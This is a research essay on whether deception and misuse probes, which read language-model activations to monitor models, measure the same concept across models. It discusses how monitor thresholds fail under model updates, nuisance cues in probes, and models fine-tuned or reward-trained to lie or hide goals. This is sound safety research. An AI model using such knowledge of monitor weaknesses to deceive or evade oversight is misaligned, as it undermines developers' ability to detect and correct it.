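# Testing whether a probed concept means the same thing across different AI models

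## What a probe measures and how its meaning can differ between models

A probe is a small classifier that converts a language model's internal activity into a score for one concept, such as deception or harmful intent. Researchers have trained deception probes in many models and often report finding a "deception direction" in each. But the probes may not all measure the same concept, and a score of 2 in one model may not mean the same as a score of 2 in another. Psychologists faced the same problem when they gave one questionnaire to people in different countries. They learned to test for a property called measurement invariance, and many of their methods also work on probes.

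The question now matters in practice because companies monitor deployed models by reading their activations, and those models keep changing. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes research that informed the misuse probes Google now runs on its Gemini models. OpenAI runs classifiers on two models, Sol and Terra, that read activations and can stop an unsafe answer while the model is still producing it, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Anthropic considers such monitors more urgent than before because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so a monitor that reads only text may miss it. OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 in August 2026, about a month after its release, under the same set of safeguards. Such a monitor depends on the internal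 geometry of one checkpoint (one saved version of a model's weights), as Duan points out in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026), while developers often compress or fine-tune the models they deploy.

### Activations, directions and scores

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each of its layers the model represents every token by a long list of numbers, called activations. If the list has d entries, each token corresponds to a point in a d-dimensional space, and d usually runs to the thousands. A linear probe multiplies each entry by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

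score = w · x + b

Here x is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is the constant. The vector w is the probe's direction. The score depends only on how far x lies along this direction, so moving x at right angles to it has no effect. Kramár and colleagues average the weighted sum over all tokens of a prompt, at one layer from the middle of the model, and trigger a safeguard when the result passes a threshold.

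The simplest way to find the weights is to take the difference of class means. A researcher collects activations for deceptive and for honest texts, averages each set, and subtracts the honest average from the deceptive one, which gives a vector pointing from the honest activations toward the deceptive ones. Logistic regression takes more computing. It searches for the w and b that bring a predicted probability, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), as close as possible to the labels 1 (deceptive) and 0 (honest). *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) treats logistic regression on one layer as the baseline for activation monitoring, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) adds linear probes to a safety system to reduce the computing it needs. Probes can also be nonlinear. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber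 Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) uses a small recurrent network with about 350,000 parameters, which carries information forward from earlier tokens and also produces a single score.

With logistic regression, a score of 2 is a log-odds, meaning that the probe estimates the odds that the text is deceptive as e² to 1, or about 7.4 to 1, given the mix of texts in its training set. The score measures confidence in the label rather than the amount of deception. It also depends on how the probe is trained. Researchers usually penalise large weights to keep the probe from fitting noise, and a heavier penalty pulls all the scores closer together. With class means, the scale of the activations affects the score through both w and x, so if one model's activations are ten times larger than another's, its scores are a hundred times larger.

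Most papers avoid all this by reporting AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive text scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score or adding 10 to each leaves it unchanged. Two probes with an AUROC of 0.95, each in its own model, may therefore have quite different units and zero points. They may not even respond to the same thing, since a probe can rank its test texts almost perfectly by detecting another attribute that differs between the classes, such as length.

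### Why the angle between two directions is no test

We often can't check whether two models share a deception direction by measuring the angle between their probes' weight vectors, because the angle is undefined when one vector has, say, 3,000 entries and the other has 4,000. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested what happens to a probe when a developer replaces the model beneath it. They had to leave out the step from Gemma-2 to Gemma-3 because the two models' activations have different numbers of entries.

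Probe directions from two models are hard to compare even when they have the same length, because entry 100 in one model has no particular relation to entry 100 in a separately trained model. In principle, a developer could rotate all of a model's activations and build the opposite rotation into the weights that use them. The model's outputs would stay the same, but the directions inside it would change. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions are typically within about a degree of a right angle. So even if two models represented deception identically except for such a rotation, the measured angle between their deception directions would most likely be near 90 degrees.

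Differences in scale also complicate comparisons between probes. Stretching an entire activation space evenly changes the scores but not the angles, while stretching some axes more than others changes both. Versions of the same model usually share their axes, so the angle between their directions is meaningful, but it can still mislead. Shire and Kim cite work by Tsatsos, who moved probes from base models to their instruction-tuned and distilled successors and found that the angle between two models' safety directions poorly predicted whether a probe still worked.

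Some researchers handle the mismatch by building a map between activation spaces. For example, *Rift* (2026) replaces each activation with its similarities to 48 neutral prompts that all the models share. The alternative is to compare the probes' scores instead of their directions. The researcher runs the same texts through both models, scores them with a probe in each, and asks whether the two sets of scores relate to deception in the same way. Stating that question precisely requires some psychometrics.

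### The measurement model

Researchers can't observe deception in a model directly, just as they can't directly observe an attitude in a survey. Psychometricians call such an unobserved attribute a construct, and the observable scores meant to reflect it indicators. *Measurement invariance in the social sciences* (Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of attitudes toward immigration, with three survey items as indicators: whether a country should welcome immigrants, support them on arrival, and encourage them to come. For deception, the indicators might be scores from three probes: one for role-played lies, one for false statements under pressure, and one for concealed goals.

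Deception has to be defined before anyone can measure it. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) defines it as "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model itself believes to be false, and leaves out misleading truths and intent. In one of the paper's experiments, two models deny having a certain hidden goal in exactly the same words, but the denial is true for one model and a lie from the other. The level of deception therefore depends on both the text and the model that produced it.

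The measurement model links each indicator to the construct. For probe j in model g:

x_jg = ν_jg + λ_jg · η + ε_jg

The probe returns the score x, and η (eta) is the level of the construct, in this case deception. The loading λ (lambda) is how much the score rises when the construct rises by one unit. The intercept ν (nu) is the score at a construct level of zero, and the error ε (epsilon) covers everything else that affects the score. The loading and intercept describe how the score responds to deception, and a researcher has to estimate them from data. They are different from the probe's weights w and constant b, which describe how the probe computes its score from activations and which a researcher can look up.

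Suppose a probe has an intercept of 0 and a loading of 2 in model A, and an intercept of 1 and a loading of 0.5 in model B. Ignoring error, the scores are as follows.

| Level of deception | Score in model A | Score in model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 2.5 |

A score of 2 means level 1 in model A but level 2 in model B. A text at level 2 in model A scores higher than a text at level 3 in model B. If the errors in A are four times as large as those in B, the two probes separate deceptive from honest texts equally well, so they have the same AUROC.

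The study of such differences developed in psychology and survey research. Leitgöb and colleagues trace the standard method, which fits the measurement model to several groups at once and compares the estimates, to a 1971 paper by Jöreskog, and the now usual hierarchy of invariance levels to Meredith's 1993 work. Meredith defines a score as invariant if, among cases with the same level of the construct, it has the same distribution in every group. In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) apply this definition and the equation above to language models. They object that people interpret models' results on personality and intelligence tests as if the tests worked for models as they do for humans, without checking.

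A probe consists of weights on one model's activations, so a researcher who moves to a new model normally has to train a new probe. The two probes share only a training method and a set of training texts, whereas questionnaire respondents in Germany and the United States get the same items, translated if necessary. There is therefore less reason to expect equal loadings and intercepts by default with probes than with a questionnaire.

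### Three claims in one phrase

"The same deception direction" can mean that the probes track the same thing in both models. The invariance literature calls this configural invariance, meaning that the same indicators measure the same construct in every group. It would fail if scores for role-played lies and for concealed goals rose and fell together in one model but not in the other. The phrase can also mean that a unit of score stands for the same amount of deception in both models, which requires equal loadings (metric invariance), or that the same score stands for the same level of deception, which requires equal intercepts as well (scalar invariance). Each claim includes the one before it. None of them implies that the models are equally deceptive. Leitgöb and colleagues warn against that confusion, because invariance makes scores comparable but they may still differ greatly.

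Detecting deception within a single model requires none of the three. The developer only has to know that the probe works in that model, and can set the threshold for that model. Alfano and colleagues choose their thresholds so that the probe flags at most 1% or 5% of harmless validation conversations. They set separate thresholds for user requests and for the model's replies, because harmless requests and harmless replies have different score distributions. Since a single threshold may not fit different kinds of text even within one model, it is unlikely to fit different models.

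The claim that several models share a concept of deception requires only that their probes track the same thing. Comparing effect sizes also requires the probes' scores to have the same units. Suppose a new system prompt lowers the average deception score by 0.8 in one model and by 0.4 in another. The prompt worked twice as well in the first model only if a one-point change means the same in both. This may not hold for logistic regression probes, because their scores spread out as the two classes become easier to separate. If the honest and deceptive activations form bell-shaped clouds of the same shape, D standard deviations apart, the average scores of the two classes differ by D². Increasing the separation from 2 to 3 standard deviations therefore widens the gap from 4 points to 9, while AUROC rises only from 0.92 to 0.98.

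A common remedy is to report everything in standard deviations. *Don't Ask* (2026) reports how many standard deviations a model's numerical rating of itself changes per standard deviation of the probe score, for eight models. This removes arbitrary scaling, but the units may still differ between models because a standard deviation also depends on how much the concept varied among the texts. If the concept varied twice as much in one model as in another, a standard deviation in the first covers roughly twice as much of it.

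Ranking models by deceptiveness, or using one alarm threshold for all of them, requires the same probe score to indicate the same level of the concept in each model. Shire and Kim show that a threshold can fail badly even between versions of the same model. They trained probes for harmful prompts, set a threshold that flagged about 1% of harmless ones, and then applied the same weights and threshold to an updated version of the model. False alarms at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by half or more in one. In the worst case, between the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B, the false alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. A later Mistral update instead reduced the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught from 74% to 37%. AUROC changed by less than 0.006 in all 18 comparisons, so a developer who tracked only AUROC would have missed these changes.

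Equal levels do not quite guarantee equal false-alarm rates either, since noisier scores cross a threshold more often. Developers can avoid the whole problem by setting a new threshold for each model. When Shire and Kim reset their thresholds using harmless prompts, the false-alarm rate returned to its target in all nine comparisons where they report this fix. This equalises how often the alarm goes off on harmless text, but the level of harm or deception that triggers it can still differ between models. Resetting thresholds also does not help with ranking models.

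## Choosing the concept, the models, the texts and the probes

Before testing whether deception scores mean the same thing in two models, a researcher has to decide what counts as deception, which models and texts to compare, and how to obtain the probes. The definition comes first because it determines whether the same text can be deceptive in one model and honest in another.

### Defining the concept

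If a model says that the capital of Australia is Sydney, its statement is false, but the model may be mistaken. It lies only if it believes something else. If a system prompt told it to answer incorrectly, the answer is an instructed lie, and it is unclear whom the model deceives, since whoever wrote the prompt expects a false answer. A model can also mislead without saying anything false, by strategically leaving out a fact the user needs. Probes for false statements, statements the model believes false, instructed lies and strategic omissions may measure four different constructs, even if their developers call them all deception probes.

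Published definitions of lying differ in what they require. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement that contradicts the model's belief and that the model wants the receiver to accept as true. It builds the intent into its scenarios instead of checking for it, and it leaves out omissions. Liars' Bench (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 72,863 lies and honest answers, does not require this intent. According to *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026), Liars' Bench counts a model as lying when it asserts something it believes to be false, and defines its belief as whatever it consistently asserts when nothing pressures it to lie. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) adds that the model must know it is lying in the context where it lies, so holding the contrary belief in some other conversation isn't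 enough.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, focus on a narrower concept, strategic deception, in which an AI system systematically tries to cause a false belief in someone else to bring about some outcome. Many apparent examples may not qualify. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice may be reacting to the name, much as an opossum plays dead when threatened, without aiming to change what Alice believes. Role-play is another doubtful case. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a scenario from the MASK benchmark in which a secret service agent has to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini's reply included stage directions such as "I snap to attention", so it was probably writing fiction, but the benchmark would label the reply dishonest.

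Hollinsworth and colleagues' definition, "knowing falsehoods", is probably the most workable for comparing models, because researchers can check a belief by asking questions but have no comparable check for intent. However, the definition misses omissions.

The choice of models and texts affects what a probe detects. Cooney and colleagues tested probes on trivia questions that a system prompt told the model to answer falsely, and then on 13 models that they had fine-tuned to hide a behaviour or a belief. The median AUROC of a probe trained on pairs of honest and dishonest instructions fell from 0.91 to 0.75. To check whether fine-tuning had caused the drop, they put one of the secrets, knowledge of the user's gender, into an ordinary model's system prompt. The AUROC was only 0.68, so this probe detects that kind of lie poorly whether it comes from a prompt or from fine-tuning. Another probe,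 which reads the activations while the model answers the question "did you lie?", reached at least 0.90 on the prompted secret but a median of 0.75 on the fine-tuned models, so fine-tuning itself seems to have caused its drop.

### Checking what a model believes

To find out what a model believes, Ren and colleagues ask it about the same fact three times in neutral wording, and add two indirect questions for yes-or-no facts. If the answers are inconsistent, they record that the model has no belief, and its statement under pressure does not count as a lie. An AI judge extracts the answers. The automated result matched the researchers' own labels on 86.4% of 150 hand-labelled examples.

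This method assumes that the model keeps its belief when the prompt changes, which may not be true. Smith and colleagues used a system prompt to tell Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and then found it very difficult to get Gemini to drop the claim. They think the prompt had changed Gemini's belief about its identity, in which case the claim was not a lie. After a MASK scenario, by contrast, telling Gemini "You can stop roleplaying now" almost always returned it to its real identity.

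Errors in the answer key also produce false labels. One part of Liars' Bench counts a model as lying if it answers a hazardous question correctly in harmless contexts but incorrectly when the prompt stresses the danger. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answer key for samples from Llama 3.3 70B. It disagreed with the key on 13% of the samples labelled honest and 34% of those labelled as lies. The checking model makes mistakes too, but an error rate near a third among the lies would seriously distort any estimate of a loading.

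Researchers could avoid these difficulties by fine-tuning a model to hide something they choose, but only if the model believes that what it says is false. Fine-tuning trains a model's outputs, so the model may learn to produce a denial without that belief. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of open-weight models fine-tuned to deceive or to conceal something, and found limited evidence that the models hold the beliefs they are supposed to lie about. The developers of three families had checked only that the models behaved as intended. For another three, Cooney and colleagues could not rule out that the models had learned a conditioned response. The evidence was best for the remaining family, whose models "know" the user's gender and deny it. Al Zami and colleagues cite this work as showing that such models often lack the belief, but the survey shows only that nobody has demonstrated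 the belief well enough for the models to serve as ground truth.

Cooney and colleagues tested the gender models further with tasks that make the user's gender relevant without asking about it. In one task, the model translates a first-person sentence into French, where "I went" is *je suis allé* for a man and *je suis allée* for a woman. An earlier model trained to believe that the user is female still assumed a male user 23% of the time. For their own models, Cooney and colleagues kept only training examples in which the written reasoning clearly showed the belief. These models acted on the belief in 60% of cases when built on Qwen 3.5 27B and in 78% when built on Qwen 3.6 27B. Even a model that fully held the belief would score below 100%, because some tasks have acceptable answers that do not depend on gender.

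They acknowledge a limitation of their approach. Verifying a hidden belief means detecting the lie by some method, so the verified lies are only those that the method can catch. Verification through written reasoning favours detectors that read the reasoning, and it leaves out models that deceive without writing anything down. Asking a model about itself is no substitute, since Llama 3.3 70B falsely admitted to four hidden behaviours in 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, compared with at most 2.5% for two Qwen models. A belief check that works in one model may therefore fail in another, so researchers need to validate it in each.

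### When the label depends on the model

The truth of the sentence "the blue whale is the largest mammal" depends only on the sentence and the world, so a researcher can label it once and use the label for every model. Lies need separate labels for each model, as Hollinsworth and colleagues' example of the identical denials shows. Ren and colleagues put the same scenarios to many models, and the share of cases in which a model lied ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Many of the labels from Grok 2 would therefore be wrong for Claude.

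The same words can be a lie or an honest answer even within one model. Al Zami and colleagues found 190 replies from Llama 3.3 70B that read exactly "I do not know the answer" in a part of Liars' Bench where models report whether they know the answer to a question. In 78 cases the model had given the right answer elsewhere, so the reply was a lie. In the other 112 it was honest. If two models with different knowledge gave this reply to the same set of questions, they would be lying on different ones.

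Models may also interpret the same situation differently. Smith and colleagues asked four Google models whether they would expect to see various prompts in real use. All but Gemma 3 27B judged most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from real applications. The same scenario might therefore lead Gemma to lie and Gemini to write fiction.

In the measurement model, text i has level η_iA in model A and η_iB in model B. These levels can differ if the concept depends on the model, as lying does, so a difference in probe scores might reflect a real difference in lying. If the concept depends only on the text, the researcher can usually assume that the levels are equal, and a systematic difference in scores must then come from how the probes respond. This assumption can fail, because a model that has never learned a fact can't represent the sentence stating it as true. One remedy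 is to keep only statements that both models judge correctly under neutral questioning.

Lies require more work. The researcher can let each model write its own reply to the same prompt and label each reply against that model's beliefs, but the two models then process different texts. The researcher can instead write the reply, which keeps it constant, but then the model did not choose to lie. Al Zami and colleagues did this by inserting the same denial after 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, and they checked the answerable questions again for every further model. The researcher can also keep only texts that have the same label in both models, but this removes the cases in which the models differ most. Applying one model's labels to another has a drawback, which experiments on sycophancy have measured.

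### Texts or model variants as cases

In a psychological study, the cases are people, the items are questions, and the groups are populations. An AI study can fill these roles in two ways.

| | Scenario design | Variant design |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | Texts or transcripts | Variants of each AI model, such as system prompts, checkpoints or fine-tunes |
| Items | Scores from several probes | Scenarios |
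| Groups | AI models | AI models, each with its variants |
| Sample size | Hundreds or thousands of texts | Often only dozens of variants |
| Main weakness | Shows how deception varies between texts, not how deceptive a model is in general | Variants are scarce and resemble one another |

The scenario design suits testing whether probes work alike in two models, because texts are easy to produce and each probe gives every text a score. The variant design is closer to a questionnaire, since every variant is scored on all the scenarios, and it helps to find individual scenarios that work differently in different models. However, it is hard to get enough variants. AuditBench, one of the families that Cooney and colleagues surveyed, has 56 fine-tuned models, made up of four versions for each of 14 hidden behaviours. It is easier to create many variants with system prompts, but a system prompt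 may change a model's beliefs or start a role-play, as it did with Gemini.

Both designs require a defined population. Sühr and colleagues point out that developers of psychological tests calibrate them for a particular group, such as English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89, and that the results need not hold outside it. In the scenario design, the population consists of texts. Equal loadings for one-sentence lies about trivia would be weak evidence of equal loadings for long transcripts of an agent at work. In the variant design, equal results across system prompts might not hold for fine-tunes.

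The number of texts can also overstate the amount of evidence. Cooney and colleagues' trivia set has about 5,000 samples but only 128 system prompts, and each question appears once with an honest prompt and once with a lying one. Samples that share a prompt or a question are not independent, so the analysis should treat them as clusters.

### Why the usual comparison of groups does not fit

The standard test of invariance assumes that the groups are independent samples, such as Germans and Americans. Running the same texts through two models breaks this assumption, because an unusual text that raises a probe's score in model A may well raise the corresponding score in model B. The data are paired, like answers from both members of a couple or from one person on two occasions.

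Psychologists have an established method for such data. *Analysing, Interpreting, and Testing the Invariance of the Actor-Partner Interdependence Model* (Gareau, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2016) recommends putting both partners' answers into one statistical model, as researchers do with repeated measurements. *A Tutorial in Longitudinal Measurement Invariance and Cross-lagged Panel Models Using Lavaan* (Mackinnon, Curtis and O'Connor, 2022) arranges repeated measurements with one row per participant and a column for every item on every occasion. With four probes in each of two AI models, each text has one row and eight columns. The analysis then estimates a construct for each AI model, lets the two constructs correlate, and lets the errors of the same probe correlate across the AI models.

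These correlated errors are what separates a shared construct from a shared quirk. Under the measurement model, probe j in model A and a different probe k in model B covary only through the constructs:

Cov(x_jA, x_kB) = λ_jA · λ_kB · Cov(η_A, η_B)

For the same probe in both models there is an extra term:

Cov(x_jA, x_jB) = λ_jA · λ_jB · Cov(η_A, η_B) + θ_j

Here θ_j (theta) is the covariance of the two errors. A probe trained on role-played lies may respond to theatrical language in both models, which would make θ_j positive. With all loadings equal to 1, a construct covariance of 0.5 and a θ_j of 0.3, different probes covary by 0.5 across models and matching probes by 0.8. An analysis that leaves out θ_j attributes all of the 0.8 to the constructs, so it overstates how closely they agree.

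Leaving correlated errors out of the analysis can greatly inflate a correlation. *Social Emotional Learning Competencies in Belize Children*, a study that tested children twice, reports a correlation of 0.590 between the two measurements of one trait without the correlated errors and 0.121 with them. The average of all correlations fell much less, from 0.330 to 0.266. In *Dyadic Invariance of the Positive Sexuality Scale in Chilean Heterosexual Couples*, the error correlations between partners were modest, from 0.026 to 0.229. They may be higher for probes, because two models process exactly the same text, whereas two partners only answer the same question.

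Ignoring the pairing also distorts the significance tests. The variance of the difference between two estimates is the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance. A method that assumes independence sets the covariance to zero, so if the estimates are positively correlated, it overstates the uncertainty and can miss real differences between models. Sakaluk proposes in *Dyadic Measurement Invariance and Its Importance for Replicability in Romantic Relationship Research* that neglecting the dependence between partners may be one reason some findings fail to replicate.

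The paired analysis needs more data because it fits more variances and covariances: 36 for four probes in two models, compared with 20 when the models are analysed separately. Gareau and colleagues warn that large matrices can lead to poor fit or prevent the estimation from converging. *Interpersonal reactivity index adaptation among expectant seroconcordant couples with HIV* cites a guideline that 200 pairs give reasonable statistical power and 400 give adequate power. A scenario study can easily reach 400 texts. With thousands of texts, a researcher could also assign each one at random to one of the models and use the ordinary method for independent groups, but would then lose the direct comparison on each text.

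### Refitted or carried probes

Refitting means training a new probe in each model by the same recipe. Cooney and colleagues did this for every model they tested, including each fine-tuned one. The method works for any pair of models and allows each to represent the concept in its own way. But probes trained by the same recipe may not behave the same way. When Cooney and colleagues replaced one probe's training data with a more varied set, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) rose from 0.84 to 0.92 in Qwen 3.6 27B but fell from 0.95 to 0.82 in the closely related Qwen 3.5 27B. In another experiment, refitting changed what a probe measured. The researcher should at least fix the training texts, the penalty on large weights and the rule for choosing a layer before looking at the results.

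A carried probe keeps the weights it learned in model A. A map M, typically fitted on neutral text, converts model B's activations into their counterparts in A, and the probe reads the converted activations:

score = w · (M x_B + c) + b = (Mᵀw) · x_B + constant

The second form shows that a carried probe is a linear probe in model B, with direction Mᵀw. If the researcher fits M by ordinary least squares, this direction is the one that best predicts A's probe score from B's activations on the neutral texts. A carried probe can therefore reproduce A's scores even if B does not use the concept, as long as B's activations contain enough information about the text to predict those scores. It can also fail when B does have the concept, because a map fitted on neutral texts may not capture how the two models represent deceptive text.

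Refitted probes are therefore the better default for testing whether two models have the same construct. Carried probes test only whether what the probe reads in A is also linearly readable in B. Their advantage is that retraining cannot change their units, although the map can. Using both helps when they disagree, because the researcher then knows to check the map and the training recipe before drawing conclusions about the models.

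### Why one probe is not enough

With a single probe, a researcher can't tell a difference in deception from a difference in how the probe responds. Using several probes for the same construct makes it possible to separate the two, and four is the practical minimum. Three probes in one AI model yield six variances and covariances, and a statistical model with one construct has six parameters to estimate from them (two loadings after fixing the third to set the unit, three error variances and the variance of the construct). The statistical model can therefore reproduce the data whether or not the three probes share a construct. Four probes yield ten variances and covariances for eight parameters, so the statistical model can fail to fit the data.

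The fourth probe also leaves three for the comparison if one relates to the concept differently across models. Gareau and colleagues measured relationship satisfaction with four items and found that one had a loading of 0.49 for men and 0.75 for women. They let that loading differ and compared the partners using the other three items.

Four nearly identical probes would not help. Cooney and colleagues trained versions of their follow-up probe that differed only in the question: "did you lie?", "were you being honest?" and "was the answer truthful?" These three would agree partly because they were trained on the same conversations, so the common factor would include whatever is peculiar to those conversations.

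The indicators should instead come from different training sets, and varying the instructions in those sets probably matters more than varying the facts. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 probes on true and false facts that followed either an honest or a dishonest instruction. They varied the instruction pair, the set of facts, the layer and the tokens. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC in Gemma 2 9B and 71.0% in Llama 3.3 70B, while the set of facts explained only 2.5% and 4.5%. Using four sets of facts with the same instructions would therefore produce nearly the same probe four times. A better set might combine probes trained on instructions to conceal, to bluff, to give in to pressure and to lie outright.

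With too much variety, on the other hand, the probes may not measure a single construct. Using the standard instructions, Natarajan and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.374 on one group of MASK scenarios, so the probe tended to score honest replies above lies. Instructions about dishonesty under pressure raised the AUROC to 0.697. If lies under pressure and concealment turn out to be separate constructs, each needs its own four probes.

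## Ruling out cues that every model shares

If the deception probes in several models all respond to prompt length, their scores can agree closely and pass every invariance test without measuring deception. Researchers therefore need to rule out shared cues before they test for invariance. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) proves that a high AUROC is not enough to rule them out.

Let T be 1 for a deceptive text and 0 for an honest one. Let N be 1 if the text has some other attribute, such as a role-play framing, and 0 if it doesn't. Klein calls such an attribute a nuisance. Now compare two scores:

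s₁ = T

s₂ = T + αN, with 0 < α < 1

Under s₂, every deceptive text scores at least 1 and every honest text scores at most α, which is less than 1. Both scores therefore rank every deceptive text above every honest one, so both have an AUROC of 1. But adding a role-play framing to an honest text raises s₂ by α and leaves s₁ unchanged. If α is 0.8, the framing moves the honest text's s₂ score most of the way to that of a deceptive text.

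Invariance tests can miss such a mixture too. Suppose that in every model, probe j returns

x_j = ν_j + λ_j · (T + αN) + ε_j

with the same loadings and intercepts everywhere. The measurement model then fits, with T + αN in place of the construct η, and configural, metric and scalar invariance all hold. Nothing in the scores shows that the construct includes role-play as well as deception. The fit would be just as good if the probes responded only to role-play. Misfit appears when, say, two of the four probes pick up the nuisance much more than the other two. If all four pick it up equally, the tests can pass even when α is 0.8 in one model and 0.2 in another, although the two constructs will then correlate less than perfectly. So invariance is necessary for comparing deception scores across models, but it isn't sufficient to show that they are deception scores.

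Shared nuisances are a serious risk because researchers usually train every model's probe on the same texts. All the probes can then pick up any attribute that accompanies deception in those texts.

### Equally accurate probes, different nuisances

Klein measured how large the nuisance part gets in practice, using 70 probes per setting in each of two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. In restaurant reviews, the target was the opinion of the service and the nuisance was the opinion of the food. In biographies, the target was occupation (surgeon or nurse) and the nuisance was gender. Two more settings used product reviews, with negative sentiment as the target and either negations or first-person words as the nuisance. Klein resampled the training texts so that target and nuisance agreed in 50%, 70% or 90% of them.

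The test relies on edits that change only the nuisance. In the biographies, a language model swapped the person's first name, pronouns and gendered nouns. In the product reviews, it made changes such as "doesn't work" to "fails". The restaurant edits came from people. Two language models then judged every edit, and Klein kept those that both accepted. The result for each probe is a ratio:

nuisance shift = average change in score when an edit flips N ÷ average score gap between the two target classes

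This ratio equals α in the example from the proof. The probes in the table were trained on texts where target and nuisance agreed 90% of the time. The table shows the range of nuisance shifts among probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best probe's, within a margin of 0.01.

| Target and nuisance | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion of service, opinion of food | 0.54 to 0.83 | 0.25 to 0.63 |
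| Occupation, gender | 0.09 to 0.42 | 0.11 to 0.33 |
| Sentiment, first-person words | 0.11 to 0.22 | 0.06 to 0.25 |
| Sentiment, negation | 0.03 to 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.11 |

For the worst restaurant probe, rewriting only what a review said about the food moved the "service" score 83% of the way to the other class. Replacing neutral words with synonyms, as a placebo, typically moved scores only 1% to 6% of the way.

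AUROC did not show which probes were affected. Its rank correlation with the nuisance shift ranged from −0.61 to 0.38 across settings. Checking that a probe responds to its target didn't help either, because all the near-best restaurant probes responded fully when the opinion of the service changed, however sensitive they were to food.

The usual practice of choosing the most accurate probe in each model gave average food shifts of 0.69 in Qwen and 0.41 in Gemma. The two "service" scores therefore mix service and food differently, and comparing them would partly mean comparing how much each one reflects food.

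The training texts caused most of the problem. When the target and the nuisance were unrelated in training, the average shift stayed within 0.08 for the near-best probes in three settings, though it reached 0.28 for restaurant reviews in Qwen. When Klein made first-person words accompany negative sentiment in training, the probes picked up those words more than they picked up negation. A researcher might not think of first-person words as a risk, because they are about equally common in positive and negative product reviews.

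A simple remedy is to choose the probe with the highest AUROC on texts where target and nuisance disagree. In every case where the usual choice was sensitive to the nuisance, this reduced the shift by 0.02 to 0.15 and lowered average AUROC by at most 0.012.

The exact shifts are uncertain because the edits are imperfect. The judges accepted only 41% of the restaurant edits, and two other language models rated 12% to 22% of the accepted negation edits as wrong. However, the ranking of probes by nuisance shift barely changed when Klein used looser or stricter filters.

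### When truth and the expected answer coincide

If target and nuisance agree in every training text, the labels can't show which of them a probe should follow. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) calls this perfect aliasing and studies it with a game. The system prompt states a secret bit, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters, and the prompt assigns their meanings afresh on each trial, so a probe can't succeed by recognising a particular letter.

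On ally trials, the truth and the prescribed answer have the same label, so training a truth probe and a prescribed-answer probe on these trials produces the same probe. On rival trials, the labels are opposites, so that probe's AUROC for the truth and its AUROC for the prescribed answer add up to 1.

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. At the final layer, a probe trained on ally trials had an average AUROC for the truth of 0.006 on rival trials across three training runs of the model. A probe trained on ally and rival trials together reached 1.000 on the same activations. The truth was therefore still readable, and the first probe's low score isn't evidence that the model had learned to hide it. The first probe had ranked the trials as a prescribed-answer probe would.

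The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. The mixed probe had 700 training examples, including rival trials labelled with the truth, while the ally probe had about 350. More ally trials could not have separated the two labels, but they might have changed the fitted direction. Training the mixed probe on 350 examples would remove the difference in training set size, but Jayabahu did not do this.

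The mixed probe may also be detecting a copy of the bit that the activations retain from the prompt. To test this, Jayabahu made the model work out the bit by comparing two quantities. In Gemma, the mixed probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and later rose to 1.000, whereas a bit stated in the prompt was readable by layer 4. The delay is evidence against direct copying, but no model lied reliably in this version of the test.

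Aliased labels don't determine whether a probe will follow the truth or reverse it. In versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B that always told rivals the same value, whatever the bit was, probes trained on ally trials had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969 for the truth. In other models, the same recipe produced probes that reversed the truth. A researcher who compared refitted probes across these models might conclude that the models represent truth differently, when the training data were consistent with both kinds of probe.

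Refitting can cause the same confusion within one model. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 15 differently worded instructions to deceive rivals and trained a new probe on the ally trials for each wording. On rival trials, these probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A frozen probe, trained with one wording and applied to the other 14, scored between 0.875 and 1.000. For one of the wordings, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986 on the same rival trials, even though both had classified held-out ally trials perfectly. But freezing isn't always better. A frozen probe from the stated-bit game fell to 0.282 when the model had to infer the bit, while refitted probes reached 1.000.

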